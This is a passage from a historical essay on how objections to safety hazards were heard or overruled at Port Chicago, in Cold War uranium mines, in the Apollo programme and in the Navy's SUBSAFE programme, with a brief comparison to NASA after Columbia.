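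The Navy gave white officers leave to recover, while Black survivors cleared the wreckage and gathered the remains of the dead. On 9 August, officers at Mare Island ordered the survivors to start loading another ship. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion*, 328 men refused to work unless conditions became safer, and 70 of them changed their minds after their officers appealed to them, leaving 258. TIME's *Mutiny on Mare Island*, published during the trial, put the number at 277 and described a chaplain who offered to go to the ship with the men but could not persuade them.

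Rear Admiral Carleton Wright, who commanded the naval district, spoke to them the next day. According to HistoryNet, he told them that troops fighting on Saipan badly needed ammunition and appealed to their sense of duty. He then warned them that refusing to load was mutiny, which carried the death penalty in wartime. All but 50 eventually agreed to go back to work.

Although the other 208 men gave way, courts-martial convicted them of disobeying orders and took three months' pay, part of which reviewers later restored. In October a larger court-martial convicted the 50 of mutiny and sentenced them to between 8 and 15 years in prison. Thurgood Marshall, then a lawyer for the NAACP and later a Supreme Court justice, led their appeal. The Navy rejected it but released almost all of the men by January 1946, when the war was over and pressure was growing from the public and from Eleanor Roosevelt.

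Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro exonerated 256 of the sailors on 17 July 2024, the eightieth anniversary of the explosion. Reviewers had set aside the other two convictions long before, according to the National WWII Museum's *Navy Exonerates 256 Black Sailors Punished after 1944 Port Chicago Explosion*. The Navy's top lawyer had found that the courts tried men with conflicting interests together and denied them a meaningful right to counsel. According to Task & Purpose, the trials also took place before the court of inquiry had finished its report, which made 19 recommendations for safer loading that the defence could have used. A White House statement added that racial discrimination had tainted the trials. None of these reasons establishes that a sailor may refuse an order because it is dangerous.

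### War, military law and segregation

Officials did use wartime need as an argument against the sailors, most clearly in Wright's speech. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the prosecutor argued at the trial that neither unsafe conditions nor fear of another explosion was sufficient reason to disobey in time of war. The court of inquiry made a milder version of the same argument when it advised that crews who followed every Coast Guard rule could not load "at a reasonable rate".

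It is harder to say whether the argument persuaded anyone. Haley writes that most of the men returned after Wright explained why their work was necessary. But Wright also threatened execution in that speech, so it raised both D, the harm a man might expect from delay, and C, what he stood to lose himself. The threat probably had more effect than the explanation, since gentler appeals had persuaded only a minority the day before.

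Wartime need also does little to justify the pace of the work. The court found that, before the explosion, the Navy had not assigned enough ships to Port Chicago to use its facilities fully, although a faster crew would still have sent its own ship to sea sooner. The Navy also found time for training once it chose to. It began a fuller programme in September 1944, two months after the disaster, and trained around 500 ammunition handlers at the base between May and August 1945, many of them while Japan was still fighting. These figures come from the US Navy Bureau of Ordnance's *War Time History of U.S. Naval Magazine, Port Chicago, California* (1945).

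Military law explains much of the punishment. Sailors could not quit or strike, whereas a civilian dockworker could refuse to work on a pier he thought was unsafe, and his union required years of winch practice on other cargo before anyone could lift ammunition. Goss had opposed hiring civilians partly because they cost more and followed union rules, and he thought enlisted men would be easier to manage. The Navy could also have court-martialled sailors for disobedience in peacetime, but Wright's death threat depended on the war, so military law and the outside threat overlap as explanations.

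Racial segregation explains why the loaders were Black and why their officers discounted what they said. The court described the loaders as unreliable, emotional and inclined to "make an issue of discrimination". An officer who believed this was unlikely to take his men's advice about handling bombs. After the explosion, Congress considered paying each victim's family up to $5,000, but cut the limit to $3,000 after a Mississippi representative objected that most of the money would go to Black families. In a history written in December 1945, the Bureau of Ordnance concluded that the Navy should not use all-Black units to load ammunition.

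Segregation did not create the tonnage target, however. Goss had wanted white enlisted men for the job and would presumably have set them a target too. Kinne mixed the two motives in one sentence when he defended his blackboard. He did not think "the type of enlisted personnel assigned to Port Chicago" could keep up a satisfactory rate unless every officer remembered "the necessity for getting this ammunition out". Nobody can say how the Navy would have treated white sailors who refused to load after such an explosion, because there is no comparable case.

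Port Chicago also does not fully fit the pattern at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where managers accepted warnings that protected production. An explosion was certain to hurt the war effort, and this one destroyed two ships, a pier and nearly $10 million of government property, so even officers who cared only about tonnage had good reason to prevent it. They seem to have thought an explosion very unlikely, and the sailors who told them otherwise had no one of Oppenheimer's standing to support them.

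### Radon in the uranium mines

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promised to buy, at a guaranteed price, all the uranium ore American mines could produce. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons and got most of its uranium from the Belgian Congo. Prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines in Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico. The fullest account of what happened to the miners is *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated the government's Cold War radiation research.

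Uranium decays through a chain of elements that includes radon, a radioactive gas. Wind disperses radon from an open pit, but the gas collects in tunnels. The gas itself does little harm, because miners breathe most of it out. But it soon decays into solid radioactive forms of polonium, bismuth and lead, called radon daughters, which stick to dust, stay in the lungs and irradiate the tissue. The resulting cancer usually takes ten to twenty years to appear.

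Doctors had known for decades that uranium mining was deadly. In 1879 two researchers reported that about 75 percent of the miners in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic, died of lung cancer. Wilhelm Hueper, a German émigré at the US National Cancer Institute, reviewed the evidence in English in 1942 and blamed radon. His colleague Egon Lorenz had doubts, including a reasonable one that the radiation dose from the gas seemed too small to cause the cancers. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that earlier calculations had left out the radioactive elements that radon decays into. The estimated dose to the lungs was 76 times higher when these were included.

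The Public Health Service, a federal agency, began measuring the air in American mines in 1949. Duncan Holaday, the engineer who ran its study, reported in February 1950 that radon levels in four mines on the Navajo reservation were "beyond all expectations" and that controls must begin as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951, his colleagues told the AEC that the levels were probably high enough to injure miners, and that ventilation would solve the problem. The mines had between ten and a thousand times the recommended limit for factories, which was 10 picocuries of radon per litre of air. Even so, the participants decided that it would be "unrealistic" to set a limit for the mines and called for more research.

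### What the miners heard

Most of the mines were private, and federal researchers could not enter without the owner's permission. To get it, they agreed orally not to alarm the miners by telling them about the hazard. They also agreed not to identify individual mines in their published results. Holaday testified that every industrial survey he knew of had worked this way for decades, so the Cold War did not produce the arrangement. He also said in 1983 that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing".

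The Public Health Service examined miners for years, telling them only that it was studying their health and not what it was looking for. In June 1952 it announced that it had found "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity", which was accurate but misleading, because most of the men had been underground for less than five years. The report behind the announcement warned that conditions might seriously harm miners, and the agency restricted it to officials and mining companies. The earliest federal warning to miners that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959. It mentioned lung cancer, but not how likely a miner was to get it or what had happened in Europe.

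Members of ACHRE disagreed about whether the researchers should have accepted the owners' terms. The argument for accepting was that the researchers had no other way into the private mines and that the results would eventually save lives. Some members thought the researchers should have refused even if this ended the study. Others would have accepted the terms and then broken them once the danger was clear. The agency could have done so lawfully, because its 1951 rules let the surgeon general disclose confidential findings to prevent a grave danger to public health. It could also have studied mines on federal or Navajo land, where it had access.

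Holaday pressed the companies and the states to ventilate the mines. He never went to the newspapers, and later explained that Washington would not have noticed a "little Utah tweet" from him. This is self-censorship from a low p. Merril Eisenbud, who ran health and safety work for the AEC's New York office, suggested a reason for Holaday's silence: hardly anyone would have cared about the long-term health of a few miners while the country was testing nuclear weapons. His remark is the most direct link between the Soviet threat and silence about the mines, but he made it long afterwards and was guessing at Holaday's motives.

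### Hueper and Eisenbud

In 1952 the Colorado Medical Society invited Hueper to speak. By his account, the director of the National Cancer Institute ordered him to remove any mention of lung cancer among the European miners. The request came from Shields Warren of the AEC. Hueper refused to give the censored talk and did not attend. In a memo that year, he wrote that an AEC representative had called his statements about cancer in the mines "mere conjectures" and "not in the public interest". The first complaint was weak, since European doctors had been reporting the cancers for seventy years. The second could have referred to the uranium supply, public alarm or the AEC's reputation.

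Hueper said that Warren then asked the institute to dismiss him for "bad judgment". He kept his job, but Victor Archer, a doctor who helped to run the miners' study, recalled that Hueper's superiors forbade him to travel west of the Mississippi for research. This kept the best-informed critic of the mines from doing research there. The order to cut the talk was blocking, and the travel ban looks like retaliation.

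In 1948 Eisenbud and his office recommended that the AEC write health requirements into its contracts with mine operators. Officials in Washington replied that the law gave them no authority over health in the mines. When the New York office insisted on controlling radon if it was going to buy uranium, the AEC moved uranium purchasing to Washington. Eisenbud recalled that the head of the New York office and many of the staff resigned over the move, at least some of them because they saw it as a way to keep the AEC from getting involved in the miners' health.

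Eisenbud was still arguing in January 1956, when he told an AEC advisory committee that if the price of ore did not cover ventilation, "we will have to change the price." Another official had just explained that the plan was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud's proposal had no evident effect. The people who could act heard his objection and disregarded it.

### Uranium, legal authority and the mine owners

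The need for uranium is the obvious explanation for all this, and a federal judge accepted it. In *Begay v. United States*, which miners brought in 1979, the judge wrote that officials had needed an "uninterrupted and reliable flow" of uranium for urgent national security purposes. He also found that the Public Health Service had kept quiet for fear that miners would quit. He ruled in 1984 that the government was immune from the suit, though he thought the miners' situation called for redress.

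ACHRE disagreed with the judge. It found no evidence that officials had relied on national security as a reason not to ventilate the mines. When a lawyer asked Holaday in 1986 whether anyone had ever told him to hold back for that reason, he said no. ACHRE's evidence is better on this point, because the judge was writing three decades after the event about a government that had a strong incentive to offer a weighty excuse.

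It may have gone slightly too far, though, because worry about the uranium supply did not begin with the judge in 1984. In May 1949 an AEC engineer, A. E. Gorman, recorded a meeting at which he argued that the agency had a moral responsibility to the miners. He noted that he had "questioned the point" that health requirements in contracts might seriously affect production, so somebody had presumably made that point. One line in a memo does not show that it decided the matter.

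Beryllium is a better test, since the AEC also needed it for bombs and its lawyers had similar doubts about regulating private plants. Yet the AEC set a limit on beryllium in the air in 1948, and its New York office enforced it. ACHRE thought the essential difference was that beryllium made people ill soon after exposure. Five of the people it killed were residents near a plant in Ohio, and newspapers covered the story. Nobody developed the disease after the limit took effect.

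The AEC also treated the uranium mines it owned differently from others. It leased them to private operators and was confident that it could set conditions in the leases. In 1959 it had government inspectors visit these mines and closed sections until the operators made repairs. Radon levels fell dramatically in ten months.

| | Beryllium plants | Uranium mines leased from the AEC | Private uranium mines |
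|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AEC confident of its legal authority | No | Yes, by 1959 | No |
| Time before illness | Short | Ten years or more | Ten years or more |
| Early press coverage of deaths | Yes | No | No |
| Federal controls | 1948 | 1959 | 1967 |

The military need was present in all three columns, so it alone cannot explain why the private mines waited longest. Doubt about its legal powers mattered, since the AEC acted sooner where it had none. But the beryllium case suggests that the AEC could act despite legal doubt when people were visibly dying. It could also have asked Congress for clearer powers. As with fallout from the Trinity test, publicity prompted action after a forecast of harm had failed to.

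The owners' interests are harder to isolate because they left fewer records of their reasons. Two obvious interests were avoiding the cost of ventilation and keeping miners who might leave if frightened. ACHRE called ventilation "relatively inexpensive" but gave no figure. In 1960, however, a Colorado mining official reportedly said that 98 percent of the mines would have to stop work if the state enforced a limit proposed in 1955. Both statements could be true if fans were cheap but took time to install. In that case, a sudden limit might have interrupted the uranium supply, while a gradual one that began in 1951 probably would not have. Because the AEC was the only buyer and set the price, it could have paid for the fans, as Eisenbud said.

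The states had the clearest legal authority but little capacity to use it. In 1949 Colorado appears to have had only two industrial health inspectors for all its mines. New Mexico began enforcing a standard in 1958, and Colorado and Utah did so seriously only in the 1960s. By 1960 the Public Health Service could show that white miners were developing lung cancer at more than four times the normal rate. There was no federal limit until 1967, when Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz imposed one under a 1936 law on government contracts.

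By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in the Colorado Plateau study, compared with about 75 expected deaths. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace health research, compared white uranium miners with other men in the same states and found 371 lung cancer deaths among the miners, where about 64 would have been expected. These figures include men who went underground before Bale and Harley's discovery, so better ventilation after 1951 would not have prevented all of the extra deaths.

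### Workers who refused and experts who were overruled

The sailors and the miners were both cheap labour with little political power. The sailors knew what could happen to them because there had already been an explosion, but the miners never had the chance to refuse, because they could not see or smell the hazard and the people who measured it had promised not to tell them.

Officials punished objectors who could disrupt the work. At Port Chicago the objectors were the men loading the munitions, so when they stopped, the Navy had to force them back or meet their demands. Eisenbud and Holaday could object for years without reducing the AEC's ore supply, so officials had little reason to punish them and could carry on. Hueper was the exception among the uranium objectors. He got into trouble when he proposed telling doctors in Colorado about the danger, who might have told their patients.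 Modern whistleblower protections against dismissal would have done little for Eisenbud, who was never dismissed.

In both industries, the people being inspected could also turn inspectors away. Goss could decline the Coast Guard team in writing, and a mine owner could keep the Public Health Service out unless it promised silence. Seventeen months after the explosion, the Navy's official history suggested that naval loading stations did not need Coast Guard supervision, because qualified naval personnel should be able to do the job themselves.

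## Apollo and the Navy's submarines before and after fatal accidents

In 1963, after one of its submarines sank with everyone on board, the Navy began a programme in which engineers who are not responsible for the schedule can keep a submarine from going to sea. NASA, the American space agency, changed its rules in a similar way after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union before and after both accidents, so the rivalry alone can't explain why people heeded some warnings and not others.

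### Houbolt's letters

In 1961 NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. Most of its engineers favoured either a single giant rocket called Nova, which would carry the whole ship to the lunar surface and back, or several smaller rockets whose cargo would be joined in Earth orbit. Either way, a very heavy ship had to land on the Moon. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, wanted to leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon and send down a small lander, which would later rejoin it. This plan, called lunar-orbit rendezvous, would keep the fuel for the trip home in lunar orbit, so a smaller rocket could launch the mission.

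Many of Houbolt's colleagues thought lunar-orbit rendezvous was too dangerous. No two spacecraft had ever met in orbit, and astronauts who missed their ship 240,000 miles from Earth could not come home. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a NASA history of the dispute, they were wrong to think that rescue was impossible, and they underestimated how hard landing a huge ship would be. In this case the majority raised the safety objection, and it was largely mistaken. Houbolt mainly argued that the other plans would take too long and cost too much, although he also thought that landing such a large vehicle would be dangerous.

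On 19 May 1961 Houbolt wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, bypassing several layers of management. The letter helped prompt a new committee, but a senior official told its members at their first meeting to forget about rendezvous of any kind. They studied it anyway, but none of the six who voted ranked Houbolt's plan first. The chairman of the next committee would not discuss the plan because it was outside his instructions, and told Houbolt to write his own report. When Houbolt slipped the idea into a conference rehearsal that July, a Langley manager told him to throw out "all that nonsense".

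Houbolt feared losing his job when he wrote to Seamans again on 15 November, this time in a nine-page letter. He asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" and complained that committees worked under ground rules that excluded good ideas before anyone had examined them. Seamans replied two weeks later that such rules would harm the agency, and passed the letter to Brainerd Holmes, the head of crewed spaceflight. Holmes disliked that Houbolt had gone outside official channels, but he showed the letter to his new deputy, Joseph Shea, who went to Langley and found the analysis persuasive. In June 1962 Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre in Alabama had favoured assembly in Earth orbit, surprised his own staff by supporting Houbolt's plan. NASA's managers for crewed flight endorsed it two weeks later.

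The participants never agreed on how much the letter had mattered. Robert Gilruth, who led the group planning the crewed flights, said that NASA would have chosen the same plan without Houbolt's "somewhat frantic efforts". George Low, then a senior official at headquarters, credited the letter with bringing the idea back. Gilruth's own warning to headquarters in September 1961, that rendezvous would to some extent reduce "mission reliability and flight safety", supports Low's account. Other developments also helped. Another committee had asked for a proper comparison of the plans in August, and by early 1962 engineers in Houston could find no good way for astronauts to see the ground while landing such a large ship.

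Pressure from the space race helped Houbolt. The Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, and six days after Houbolt's first letter President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Nova would probably not have been ready in time. In the speaking-up rule, D, the loss from delay, was negative because Houbolt's plan would save time. He had also written to someone who could order a study and had no rocket of his own to defend. An engineer who wants more fire tests may find an equally open-minded reader, but would have to ask for a delay.

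### The fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above sea-level pressure, and ordinary fabrics burn violently in those conditions. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc near the floor, and used up the oxygen in about 25 seconds. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open it, and by then the men had died from the fumes. These details come from the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

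NASA's review board called the conditions of the test "extremely hazardous". Nobody had classified the test that way beforehand, because NASA reserved the label for tests with fuelled rockets, live explosives and similar dangers. As a result, no fire or medical team was standing by.

The board never identified the spark but listed six conditions that led to the disaster: a sealed cabin full of oxygen, combustible material spread through it, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable pipes carrying combustible coolant, poor provision for escape, and poor provision for rescue. The table compares this list with earlier warnings described in American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* and *Tragedy and Recovery*, which reproduce chapters of NASA's own histories.

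| Date | Who gave the warning | Subject | Match with the board's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Emmanuel Roth, in a survey for NASA | Even supposedly flame-proof materials burn in pure oxygen | Close |
| 1964 | Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company building the spacecraft | Pure oxygen is a fire hazard, especially on the launch pad | Close |
| December 1965 | General Samuel Phillips, director of the Apollo programme | The company's work is late and badly managed | Indirect |
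| September 1966 | Hilliard Paige of General Electric | A spacecraft may catch fire on the ground | Close |
| Late 1966 | Thomas Baron, an inspector at the company | Poor workmanship, dirt and broken rules | Mostly indirect |
| January 1967 | Charles Berry, NASA's medical director for crewed flight | Hazardous materials are harder to remove from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft | Close |

There is no sign that anyone tried to silence the people who saw the danger most clearly. Hendel published his warning in a professional journal while working for the contractor, and Paige gave his directly to Shea, who by then managed the spacecraft programme. Shea and his colleagues had already considered fire and concluded in March 1965 that pure oxygen was safer, simpler and lighter than a mixture of gases, and that the best protection was to keep flammable materials out of the cabin. But most of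 the studies they used were about fires in space, where astronauts in spacesuits could put out a fire by letting the oxygen escape. This did not answer the objection for a fire on the launch pad, and they had not kept the flammable materials out.

Earlier success had made the launch pad seem safe. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, told the U.S. Senate that NASA had over 3,000 hours of experience testing with pure oxygen, and that none of the astronauts had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft on the ground. A senior NASA engineer quoted in Time's *Space* called this oversight "our blind spot". The astronauts were willing to complain about other things. They had asked for 45 changes to the spacecraft, and the contractor had made 39. One of their requests was for a better hatch, mainly to make spacewalks easier. So they didn't raise the risk of fire because it didn't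 concern them, not because they were censoring themselves.

NASA had also considered a hatch that opened quickly, but rejected it because it might open by accident in space. The engineers had to choose between that danger and the danger of a slow escape, and they misjudged which was greater.

Critics at the time blamed Kennedy's deadline. Testimony by James Webb, NASA's administrator, gave them some support in November 1967. He told senators that the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge that predated the accident, but that NASA could not have applied it earlier "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example, but did not make clear whether engineers had known how to do this before the accident or had learned it since. Even if they had known, he was describing schedule pressure, and he did not mention the Soviet Union.

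### The Phillips review and Thomas Baron

Phillips took a team to North American Aviation, the contractor, in late 1965. At the start of his report, which NASA has published, he gave the reason as the company's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed. The team found late deliveries, rising costs and technical faults such as poor welding and failing tanks. So Phillips was criticising the company partly for being too slow, and the race gave him a strong reason to do that.

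NASA officials testified that the findings of Phillips's review had nothing to do with the fire. The Senate committee reported this testimony, but two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that the burned spacecraft had been on the production line during the review and that some of Phillips's conclusions resembled those of the accident review board. They did not claim that the problems Phillips found had caused the fire.

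The contractor did act on the review, but the bad news did not reliably reach people higher up. According to NASA, Webb apparently did not know that the report existed. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such document, and Congress first obtained a copy from an unofficial source. This was blocking, since Congress paid for the programme and could have acted. Mondale blamed NASA's patronising attitude to Congress and its concern for the contractor's feelings, neither of which requires a foreign enemy.

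Baron had far less power than Phillips. He inspected North American's work at the Florida launch site from September 1965 and submitted so many notes about faults that his department ran out of the forms. In *Baron Report* (1966), he recalled that most of the notes got no further than his immediate supervisor. He argued that the company should not endanger the astronauts to keep to a schedule, and that haste had put the project further behind.

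In December 1966 Baron was in hospital, sharing a room with a technical writer at the space centre. The roommate told NASA about Baron's fears, and a NASA investigator interviewed Baron twice. But NASA's managers decided the complaints were mainly the company's business and asked the company to look into them. Company officials met Baron the next day. On 5 January the company announced that it was dismissing him because it considered his leaks to reporters irresponsible. Baron then gave NASA a 57-page report, which the investigator finished copying two days before the fire.

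Baron's dismissal was retaliation, but that does not prove he was right about the danger. Company officials later admitted that about half of his charges were well founded. John Hansel, the quality control chief whom Baron trusted, found no proof of major faults and thought him "too much of a perfectionist". An engineer at the space centre joked that if NASA had heeded every complaint, it would not have reached the Moon until 2069. A manager who receives hundreds of reports about small faults may find it hard to notice a serious one.

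Baron testified in April 1967 (House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight, *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident*, 1967). When asked whether any deficiencies he had reported concerned the crew's immediate safety, he said no. He named a colleague who he said knew what had caused the fire, but the colleague denied it. By then Baron had written a 500-page report that did cover flammable materials, but it can't count as a warning because he was apparently still expanding it from a shorter report when the fire broke out. The chairman nevertheless told him he had caused the company to examine its procedures. A week later, Baron and his family died when a train hit their car.

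NASA took Baron seriously enough to send an investigator. The weakness in this channel was that NASA then handed his complaint to the organisation he was complaining about. Baron also told the subcommittee that colleagues who talked to him knew they were risking their jobs, so C, the personal penalty for speaking, was high for them too.

### What changed before the next flight

No American flew in space again until October 1968. In the meantime, NASA and its contractors built a single hatch that opened outwards in five seconds. They tested more than 500 materials and replaced the nylon cloth in the cabin with less flammable fabrics. On the pad they filled the cabin with nitrogen and oxygen, and the crew switched gradually to pure oxygen after launch. NASA also began to treat every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, with trained rescuers and proper equipment on hand.

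NASA also gave safety staff a separate line of authority. A new Office of Flight Safety, independent of the managers running the flights, reviewed designs and tests. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes further boards that checked materials, flammability and crew safety. Congress also ordered NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which would study the agency's plans and advise the administrator about hazards but had no power to stop a launch.

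The changes cost less than a manager might have feared beforehand, so D in the speaking-up rule had been smaller than it looked. NASA's cost estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent. The lunar lander and the Saturn V rocket were behind schedule anyway, and their builders used the pause to catch up. NASA had already planned several of the improvements for a later version of the spacecraft.

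Congress accepted a delay despite the rivalry. The Senate committee told NASA to put safety first even if it missed its target dates, and Brooke and Percy wrote that landing after 1970 "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". The committee still wanted to keep the date, mainly to plan the work and control costs. The Soviet programme had also stopped for reassessment after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967, so waiting may have seemed less risky than it had a year earlier.

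### The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

In November 1967 NASA was planning to fly its third Saturn V without a crew, but thirteen months later that rocket sent three men to the Moon. On the second Saturn V's flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two of its engines shut down early and another failed to restart. The lunar lander was still late, and in August Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the second Apollo crew into orbit around the Moon without one. American intelligence had reported that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon, and in September a Soviet spacecraft carried tortoises around it and back.

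If the race to the Moon still outranked safety after the Apollo 1 fire, that should be most visible in Apollo 8. It flew without a lander and so had no spare engine, and a failure of the main one in lunar orbit would have stranded the crew. In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion by sheltering in their lander and using its engine.

But NASA had its own reason to change the order of flights, since waiting for the lander would have left a crew and a rocket idle. Engineers traced and corrected the Saturn V's faults. Webb and George Mueller, then the head of crewed flight, were sceptical at first, so NASA's leaders knew the objections. NASA gave its final approval only in November, after Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit.

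The decision is therefore better evidence that NASA's leaders would accept a large risk than that they refused to hear objections. How much the Soviet flights influenced them is uncertain. Low's plan made sense without those flights, and Kennedy's deadline would explain the hurry equally well. The success of Apollo 8 does not prove that the risk was reasonable, just as earlier successes had not proved that pure oxygen was safe on the pad.

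### The loss of USS Thresher

USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank off New England during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause remains unknown, but Sullivan gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes, and the submarine kept sinking.

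*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were defective.

The condition attached to the tests is unusually direct evidence that the schedule limited a safety check. Sullivan did not mention anyone who objected, so it is not evidence that dissent was silenced. He also did not connect the hurry with the Soviet Union, although *Thresher* was among the most advanced submarines of the Cold War.

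### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. It aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Navy drawings mark every structure, system and component on which SUBSAFE's aims depend, and anyone who works on any of these parts must follow SUBSAFE's rules.

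Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies work only on documentary proof. Workers sign a record of each weld, test and repair, and the Navy keeps these records, which it calls objective quality evidence, for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however skilled the person who did it.

1. The shipyard gathers its records and states that the work meets the requirements. A Navy supervisor assigned to the yard makes a separate statement.
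2. Auditors examine a sample of the work and inspect some of the installed equipment. Other audits examine whether the shipyard's procedures are sound.
3. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the file to a senior certifying official. A representative of the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, must be there and agree, and so must the safety office.
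4. Any of these participants can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. The certifying official must also confirm that everyone concurs and discuss any dissenting opinions.
5. The submarine goes on sea trials and then has a second review before it returns to unrestricted service.

A part that misses the standard can still go to sea under a waiver, but a technical authority has to identify the risk, judge it acceptable and approve the waiver. This separation of roles matters because a programme manager whose submarine is late does not control the standard that is delaying it. Sullivan said that the Navy treats waivers as exceptions rather than the norm.

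At Port Chicago, the Coast Guard's inspectors could work only if the station's commander let them in. A SUBSAFE engineer with the same doubts can withhold agreement, and others then have to resolve the problem before the submarine sails. For hazards inside the boundary, this power raises p, the chance that an objection changes the decision. The procedure also resembles the rule-governed work that Kamphuis thought a threat would not impair.

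### The loss record and USS Scorpion

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy had put off the submarine's full safety overhaul, partly because the shipyards were overloaded and partly because it wanted submarines at sea. This suggests military demand could delay the programme even after *Thresher*. But people still dispute why *Scorpion* sank, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. When he testified in 2003, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

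The record is impressive, but something besides SUBSAFE, such as better equipment or training, must explain part of the improvement. Losses had already become rarer after the Second World War. The Navy lost *Cochino* in 1949, *Stickleback* in 1958 and then *Thresher*, and at that rate of one every six years, it would have lost six or seven more by 2003. But *Cochino* sank after a fire and *Stickleback* after a collision, and SUBSAFE was not meant to prevent either kind of accident.

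The programme also deteriorated for a time. In 1984 the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation, and in 1985 it set up an independent office to audit the work. Reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that standards had come to be treated as goals rather than requirements. The Soviet Union was still the main adversary, so the end of a threat can't explain the decline.

### Columbia and NASA's dissent process

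The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was NASA's partner on the International Space Station. Foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that engineers had had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. It also found that a fixed February 2004 date for a station flight had put pressure on the programme.

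NASA managers in 2003 had no rival, but they had a deadline and a history of success, as their predecessors had in 1967. The space race may have created Apollo's deadline, but a deadline with a different origin did similar damage in 2003, which is important evidence against blaming an enemy for every failure of this kind.

NASA had begun to study the Navy's methods before the *Columbia* accident. The two organisations started an exchange in August 2002, and 40 Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center the week *Columbia* took off. In May 2003 the Navy's reactor programme gave 45 senior NASA managers a seminar on the decision to launch *Challenger*, the shuttle lost in 1986.

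The board used SUBSAFE as one of its models. It admired how the Navy separated the people who set technical requirements from those who manage cost and schedule. The Navy also granted few waivers, whereas the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements and all waivers to them. The authority would get its funding from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

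NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, each of which reports to headquarters separately from the programme. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts, their positions and their reasons. They take the document to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical authority, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. When a decision puts people's lives at risk, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people taking the risk, or their representatives, must consent.

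NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* in July 2006 because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they also thought the crew would have a refuge. *Discovery* returned safely. Griffin had answered their concern, but he could proceed without their agreement, which a submarine's programme manager could not have done.

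### Whether reform needed a disaster

NASA and the submarine force made their major reforms after deaths, although some of the necessary knowledge came earlier. Roth had described how materials burn in oxygen three years before the Apollo fire, and *Thresher*'s shipyard had measured the bad joints. A disaster makes people take a hazard more seriously, which raises both L and p. It can also lower D, because a repair adds less delay once work has stopped. After *Thresher* sank, the Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and after the fire NASA stopped flying crews. A planned pause could also lower D without a death, which is relevant to OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

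Some changes were made without a disaster to prompt them. Houbolt changed the whole plan for reaching the Moon, and the astronauts got most of the alterations they asked for. Managers probably heeded other warnings quietly, but there is no inquiry when an accident is prevented, so nobody can compare the number of warnings that worked with the number that failed.

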